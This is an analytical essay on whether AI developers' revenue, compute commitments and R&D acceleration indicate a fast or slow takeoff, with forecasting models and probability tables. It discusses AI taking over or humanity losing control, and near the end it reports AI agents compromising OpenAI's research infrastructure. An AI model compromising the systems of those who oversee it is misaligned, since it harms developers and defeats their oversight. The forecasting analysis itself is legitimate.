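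Revenue from coding alone might be a better gauge. In their April reply, the forecasters suggested that AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers could be a sign that automation was near. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a run rate of just over $2.5 billion that February. Low prices could make this gauge misleading too, because if AI did a $100,000 job for $5,000, it could replace every programmer and still earn only a twentieth of what they used to.

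### From revenue to computing power

Revenue can also speed up the automation of AI research by funding it. Anthropic's filings give dollar figures for most of You and Bye's loop between revenue, computing power and better AI.

The money comes from customers, who paid Anthropic about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and from investors, who pay in advance for revenue they expect later. PitchBook calculated in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that a valuation of $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. From October's run rate, that requires growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year, far less than tripling.

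Anthropic then uses the money to contract for computing power. By November it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less.

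Once the chips are running, Anthropic divides them between serving customers and developing new models. If the new models are better, customers buy more, and the company can sign larger contracts.

The loop can break if sales disappoint. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion, the payments due in the first year would take 87% of it. After that, payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so Anthropic would have to find new investors or renegotiate its contracts. To keep those later payments to half of its revenue, it would need to bring in about $234 billion a year.

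The contracts also don't commit Anthropic to especially fast growth. Payments that start at $70.7 billion and total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 would grow only about 25% a year. If they doubled every year, they would reach the same total in less than three years. To keep its computing power growing at close to the recent pace, Anthropic will therefore have to sign many more contracts, and slow sales would make those contracts harder to finance.

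But the effect of slow sales would be delayed. Developers reserve chips and data centers well ahead of time, so most of the computing power for 2027 probably doesn't depend on how much Anthropic and OpenAI sold in the autumn of 2026. A slowdown in revenue now would therefore come too late to have much effect if AI research is automated in 2027, but would matter much more if automation takes until the 2030s.

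### What slower compute growth would do

Thomas Kwa's small forecasting model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, can show how much. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It treats progress as a contest between growing research effort and improvements that get harder to find:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

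f = 1 ÷ (1 + (C × S ÷ E)^(−v))

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, L is human labor, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and computing power help, β sets how quickly improvements get harder, and v sets how quickly better AI takes over more tasks.

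People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so labor is divided by 1 − f. Each remaining task gets ten times as many people as it would without AI when AI does 90% of the tasks, and a hundred times as many when AI does 99%. Computing power appears in both equations because it allows more experiments and makes the resulting AI more capable.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026 and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The median date at which AI does more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Some assumptions are deliberately cautious. For example, AI never does quite all of the work, and the model leaves out any boost from AI with better research judgment than people.

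Kwa doesn't report a separate result for slower growth in computing power, but we can calculate one from the equations. The table sets every parameter to the middle of its range, which gives a date slightly later than Kwa's median. The middle column assumes that a dollar buys a third more computing power each year.

| Growth in computing power | Growth in spending needed | AI does 99% of AI research |
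|---|---|---|
| Kwa's path: 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing | About 2-fold a year until 2029 | Early 2033 |
| 2-fold a year from 2027, slowing after 2030 as on Kwa's path | 1.5-fold a year until 2030 | Late 2033 |
| 1.5-fold a year from 2027 onward | 1.1-fold a year | About 2037 |

A mild slowdown delays automated research by less than a year, while a severe and lasting one delays it by about four years. Even Kwa's path only requires spending to double each year through 2028. So a forecast of automated research in the early 2030s doesn't depend on revenue tripling every year, as long as developers can keep spending a similar share of their revenue or investors make up the difference.

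The dates in the table are much less certain than the differences between them. Kwa found that the result depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder and how readily better AI turns into automated work, and neither is well measured. Kwa still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress hits a wall. Kwa's example of a wall includes slower growth in both computing power and staff from about 2030, with no new breakthroughs to compensate.

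### The forecasters' latest dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier throughout 2026. The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder, next to the latest combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Combined run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | $30 billion |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | $55 billion |
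| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | $105 billion (later corrected to $95 billion) |

Revenue was at most a secondary reason for these changes. In April the forecasters relied mainly on the growing length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and mentioned Claude Code's sales as a sign that the progress was real. In August they added revenue as a formal method, but their dates barely changed. They were also very uncertain, with Lifland giving a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

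The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have no human researchers than have the world's best ones and no AI. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

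Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

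METR's finding weakens both links between revenue and research. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the speed-up, although the public version of its report omits the evidence. And the AI involved was helping Anthropic's own staff, so it added nothing directly to sales. The methods in the forecasters' November summary all extrapolate trends other than revenue: AI's research judgment, how much faster employees say they work, and how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has taken over. Most point to 2027, and the one based on employees' reports points to mid-2028.

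Other people changed their minds for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasts rest heavily on one investigation of one company, and METR itself called the 80% a guess. It found speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were.

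Skeptics prefer evidence from everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Estimates based on ability scores implied that AI could reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If Naam is right, AI's test scores have greatly overstated its usefulness in research, and forecasts based on them will predict automation too early. That could also help explain why Anthropic's revenue grew so much less than its models' scores implied.

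## Which revenue paths would tell a fast takeoff from a slow one?

If OpenAI and Anthropic keep tripling their revenue until it reaches trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff becomes more likely than a fast one. A stall is much weaker evidence, because a fast takeoff could begin inside a company whose sales are flat. To interpret a stall, forecasters need other figures, such as how much computing power developers keep for their own research and how often AI succeeds at research tasks.

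### What "slow" and "fast" mean

People have used "fast" and "slow" takeoff to mean very different lengths of time. In *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarizes it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output that doubles in four years grows 18.9% a year. At the 2010s average of 3.2%, doubling takes 22 years. Even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

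Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the real thing. AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind would already transform the economy, so economic growth might reach 50% a year some years before it reached 100%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, expects the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until AI abruptly overwhelms humanity. One reason is that laws and habits slow the use of new technology. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour changes little if approval still takes months. Another is that a technology can be of little use until it reaches a certain level of quality. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, but the original AlphaFold was not.

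Their deepest disagreement is about human evolution. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that AI developers are selecting for usefulness, which evolution wasn't, so AI should become useful more smoothly. Yudkowsky thinks this assumes the conclusion. If a small change in design can produce a large jump in general ability, developers might find it before weaker AI has spread through the economy.

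Since then, weaker AI has turned out to be worth a lot of money, as Christiano expected. But the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion, is about 0.1% of world output, which is small enough to fit Yudkowsky's view too.

Other researchers avoid measuring takeoff by economic output. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that humanity could lose control of its future before economic growth accelerates at all, in which case we would learn the result of Christiano's test too late.

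### Faster progress on the same chips

In a fast takeoff, AI would have to improve faster than companies can build data centers. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen. Once AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher, a developer could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers. Those researchers could then find more algorithms.

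Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In a stripped-down version of the idea, every doubling of total past research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to efficiency. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take less than seven months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the same improvement takes about nine years.

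Forethought compared past software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and concluded that the loop would probably speed up. It measured effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out the growth in their computing power. Forethought also considered two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. It found plausible ways around both, such as making experiments more efficient.

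Experts still disagree wildly about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development through better software alone, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some think that harder problems or a shortage of computing power would stop this loop. If research needs ever more chips, someone has to pay for them, so a long stall in revenue would slow the takeoff. If better software is enough, a developer could go through a takeoff without increasing its sales.

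### Tripling is close to the dividing line

By Christiano's test, continued tripling would just barely count as a slow takeoff. A comment, evidently by Christiano, on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains why, using a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce.

Let H be human output, growing 3.2% a year, and let A be AI output, growing by a factor of g. Total output first doubles in one year when

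1.032 × H + g × A = 2 × (H + A), so A ÷ H = 0.968 ÷ (g − 2)

If revenue triples every year, g is 3, and the one-year doubling starts when AI produces 97% as much as people do. Total output has grown 2.2-fold over the four years before that, so the four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is slow.

| Growth factor of AI output per year | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth factor of total output over the four years before | Takeoff by Christiano's test |
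|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.2 | Slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2 | Slow |
| 4 | 48% | 1.7 | Fast |
| 7.5 | 18% | 1.3 | Fast |

A growth factor of about 3.2 separates a fast takeoff from a slow one. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than that in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. If AI's output sustained the same pace, the takeoff would be fast by this test, even though AI's growth had been smooth and visible for years.

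People and AI also complement each other, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. When a programmer and an AI agent produce more together than they would separately, AI raises output earlier than the model implies. One commenter gives perhaps a 30% chance that this effect would make the takeoff clearly slow, just because AI is still bad at long tasks. Another commenter expects the effect to be too small to matter.

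Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and the comment raises that to 40–50%. Most of the probability is close to the dividing line, with less than 10% on the kind of sudden jump Yudkowsky describes. When comparing revenue paths, it therefore helps to set aside Christiano's exact threshold and ask whether AI transforms the economy before or after it far exceeds human ability.

### What each view predicts

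A slow takeoff requires AI revenue to become enormous before AI far exceeds human ability. According to the same comment, the size of that revenue is probably the biggest question. Revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how one values speculative investment in AI. Current revenue is in the lower range.

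A slow takeoff could also start later. Revenue growth could fade for several years, then recover in the 2030s when a better kind of AI arrives.

A fast takeoff restricts revenue much less. Sales could triple, fade or stall before the jump, as long as AI hasn't already transformed the economy. In 2023, Christiano tried to quantify this. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think AI's highest yearly revenue beforehand will be between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue had already reached about $1 billion, which ruled out two steps, so the fast view had lost a third of its probability and the odds of a slow takeoff had risen by a factor of 1.5. By the same method, revenue of $131 billion rules out 4.1 of the six steps and raises the original odds by a factor of 3.2.

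A critic answered that fast takeoff implies nothing about the sales of earlier AI, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that it must imply at least one prediction, because if AI transformed the world gradually, that would be a slow takeoff. The critic could still hold that revenue should change our beliefs only as it grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

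The critic seems right that the factor of 3.2 applies only to people who actually spread their expectations that way. Many people who expect a fast takeoff would not have been surprised by a $100 billion industry. Revenue in the trillions would be harder to reconcile with that expectation.

If there is no takeoff, AI becomes a large but ordinary industry, and revenue growth slows as it has at nearly every other company. Revenue might still pass $1 trillion.

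### Four paths

The table gives illustrative chances of four revenue paths from late 2026 to late 2029, or until AI far exceeds human ability if that happens sooner. "No takeoff" means no takeoff before 2035.

| Revenue path | If slow takeoff | If fast takeoff | If no takeoff | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling continues into the trillions | 35% | 15% | 2% | Slow and fast |
| Growth fades smoothly | 25% | 20% | 55% | Slow and fast |
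| Revenue stalls while ability jumps, because developers keep computing power for research | 5% | 25% | 3% | Slow and none |
| Revenue stalls, then accelerates again | 30% | 15% | 15% | Fast and none |

The columns add up to less than 100% because they leave out some outcomes. Revenue could stall for good without any jump in ability, which in the example has a 5% chance under either kind of takeoff and a 25% chance with no takeoff. A fast takeoff could also arrive while revenue was still growing quickly but below $1 trillion, which accounts for the remaining 20% in the fast-takeoff column.

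Continued tripling fits a slow takeoff best. AI would be doing more and more paid work while people still ran most of the economy, as Christiano predicted. Continued tripling is less likely under a fast takeoff, partly because revenue wouldn't reach $1 trillion until late 2028 even if it tripled every year, and a fast takeoff might come first. One more tripling would be strong evidence against AI being an ordinary product, but it would hardly help distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one, because revenue in 2027 would look the same under both.

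Revenue growth at fast-growing companies usually fades smoothly, so a smooth fade would be evidence against a takeoff. It would be only weak evidence against a takeoff in the 2030s, because growth could fade as customers finish adopting today's AI and pick up again when better AI appears.

On the third path, a developer deliberately gives up sales. It might do so if it thought faster research was worth more than the lost revenue, or that its best model was too dangerous to sell. But a developer that stops serving customers may lose them to a rival, and most developers need sales to reassure their investors. This is why the table lists only a 25% chance of this path even if the takeoff is fast.

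Both companies have already followed the fourth path on a small scale, slowing and then speeding up. You and Bye's description of growth as a stack of S-curves implies such pauses. A new surge would suggest that improvements in AI keep opening new markets, which is most likely in a slow takeoff, but an ordinary technology with two or three good products could also produce one.

### Updating on a stall

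A forecaster gives a slow takeoff a 35% chance, a fast takeoff 25% and no takeoff 40%. Over the following year, revenue stops growing. The forecaster doesn't yet know whether it will recover or how developers are using their computing power.

The chance of a stall under each view is the sum of the last two rows of the table and the chance of a permanent stall:

slow: 5% + 30% + 5% = 40%
fast: 25% + 15% + 5% = 45%
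none: 3% + 15% + 25% = 43%

Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 0.1400, 0.1125 and 0.1720. Dividing these by their total, 0.4245, gives new probabilities of 33%, 27% and 41%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The stall has changed each probability by no more than two percentage points.

The forecaster then learns that ability has jumped and that developers kept their chips for research. This is the third path, which has likelihoods of 5%, 25% and 3%. Applying these to the original probabilities raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 25% to 68%.

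| What the forecaster sees | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| A stall, cause unknown | 33% | 27% | 41% |
| Tripling into the trillions | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| A smooth fade | 24% | 14% | 62% |
| A stall while ability jumps | 19% | 68% | 13% |
| A stall, then a new surge | 52% | 19% | 30% |

Someone who thinks that developers would never sacrifice sales for research could lower the third path from 25% to 5% under a fast takeoff and move the other 20 points to a takeoff during rapid growth. A stall would then lower the chance of a fast takeoff from 25% to about 17%, which is still far from ruling one out.

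### Measures that explain a stall

Revenue can stop growing because developers withhold computing power, customers lose interest, or rivals cut their prices. Four other measures would help show which of these has happened.

| Measure | Developers keep chips for research | Customers lose interest | Rivals cut prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used internally | Rises sharply | Rises as idle chips go to research | Steady or falling |
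| Price at constant ability | Steady or rising | Falls | Falls fast |
| Spending per customer | Usage limits hold it down | Falls along with usage | Falls while usage rises |
| Success on research tasks | Likely to jump | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The share of computing power used internally matters most for the third path. If a developer's computing power doubles in a year and each chip serving customers earns the same as before, revenue stays flat only if the share serving customers halves. Outsiders rarely know how a developer splits its computing power. Christiano suggested that the cost of running AI might be a more robust measure than revenue, because revenue depends on whether a developer sells its AI to another company or uses it internally.

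A rising internal share can also mean that customers have left and the company has found other uses for its chips. Prices help show whether this has happened, because a company with more customers than its chips can serve has little reason to offer discounts.

The price at constant ability is what customers pay for AI that reaches a fixed test score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that competition from open-source models will likely keep the price of AI below its value to customers. Price cuts can cancel out growth in usage, so a forecaster who watches only revenue could miss that AI is spreading quickly.

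Spending per customer shows how much a business relies on AI. A company with a payroll of $100 million that spends $2 million a year on AI would spend $162 million if that spending tripled four times. This would make sense only if AI had taken over most of the company's work or greatly expanded it. Tripling that came from rising spending per customer would therefore be better evidence of a slow takeoff than tripling that came from new customers, each paying for a few chatbot subscriptions.

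Success on research tasks is the most direct of these measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose 2.9-fold in those seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would succeed at 90% of such tasks by early 2028.

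That date should not be taken as the date when research becomes automated. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate could understate progress. But a task that takes a few hours is a small part of a research project. Results also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

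OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), gives another reason for caution. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of their output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

Tests by outsiders are becoming less useful just as they are most needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

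### The paths in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's revenue stalled and growth in the combined total slowed, while AI kept getting better at research. That resembles the third path, in which developers keep computing power for themselves.

Part of the evidence fits this. OpenAI reported that in mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and that its research staff's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. In November, it reported a median of $2,400 a day. So researchers' use of agents roughly quadrupled in a few months, around the time sales stopped growing.

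OpenAI's internal use of AI was probably still too small to have caused the stall. If 2,000 researchers (an invented number) each used an average of $5,000 of AI per day over 250 working days, that would come to $2.5 billion a year, or 5% of OpenAI's run rate, while the company was about $12.5 billion short of its own expectations. Training and experiments also use computing power, but nothing published shows that OpenAI took chips away from customers to run them.

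Google's Neon model was gaining market share, so OpenAI's business customers weren't obviously short of AI either. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. Those facts fit a company with a disappointing product better than one too busy with research to sell. OpenAI also had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so a short stall wouldn't force it to cut research soon.

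Anthropic's customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, which fits the first or fourth path. Together, the revenue figures fit a smooth fade about as well as a pause before another surge, and two months of figures are too few to tell which is happening.

The stronger evidence comes from research. Anthropic's capabilities had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would imply if AI were the cause:

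1. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. To double the overall pace, software would have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Software research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If each matters equally, the labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

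Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company would also give more computing power to researchers who become more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress then takes 3.5 times the labor if computing power for research stays the same, but only twice the labor if it doubles too. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, while METR guessed about 80%.

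The objection matters for takeoff speed. If much of the acceleration came from extra chips, further acceleration would need money, and a long stall in revenue would eventually slow research. If it came mainly from AI labor, revenue would matter less and a fast takeoff would be more plausible. Outsiders can't tell which is true because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

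The acceleration might also be smaller than it appears. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when other developers' models are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that progress is visibly accelerating only when unreleased models, which bring in no revenue, are counted.

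On balance, the evidence from late 2026 makes a takeoff more likely, especially a fast one, but almost none of that evidence comes from the slowdown in sales. If AI took over within six to twelve months, as Christiano now thinks it could, the takeoff would be fast by his test, because world output is far from completing a doubling in four years.

The third path would fit better if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat well into 2027 while its agents kept succeeding at more research tasks and the company raised prices or limited customers' usage. If the company cut prices and usage still didn't grow, weak demand would be the better explanation.

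### Pauses and legal limits

Safety policy could change revenue paths for reasons unrelated to demand or takeoff speed. For example, on July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, which might have had dangerous hacking abilities.

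In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2%, according to OpenAI. Reinforcement learning on other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's run rate rose 77% that quarter, so no one could have told from revenue that its most advanced research had been interrupted.

Regulation could raise or lower AI revenue, depending on what it restricts. A limit on training would free chips to serve customers, so revenue might rise even though models had stopped improving, which could look like the early years of a slow takeoff. A rule that delayed the release of new models would hold back revenue while developers kept using those models internally, which could look like the third path.

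More such limits are possible. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

Forecasters can account for a pause at one company by comparing that company with its rivals. If growth changes only at the restricted company, and within weeks of the restriction, policy is the likely cause. A law that covered every leading developer would make that comparison impossible. Forecasters would then need to know how each company had reassigned its chips. OpenAI has disclosed this for only part of its research.
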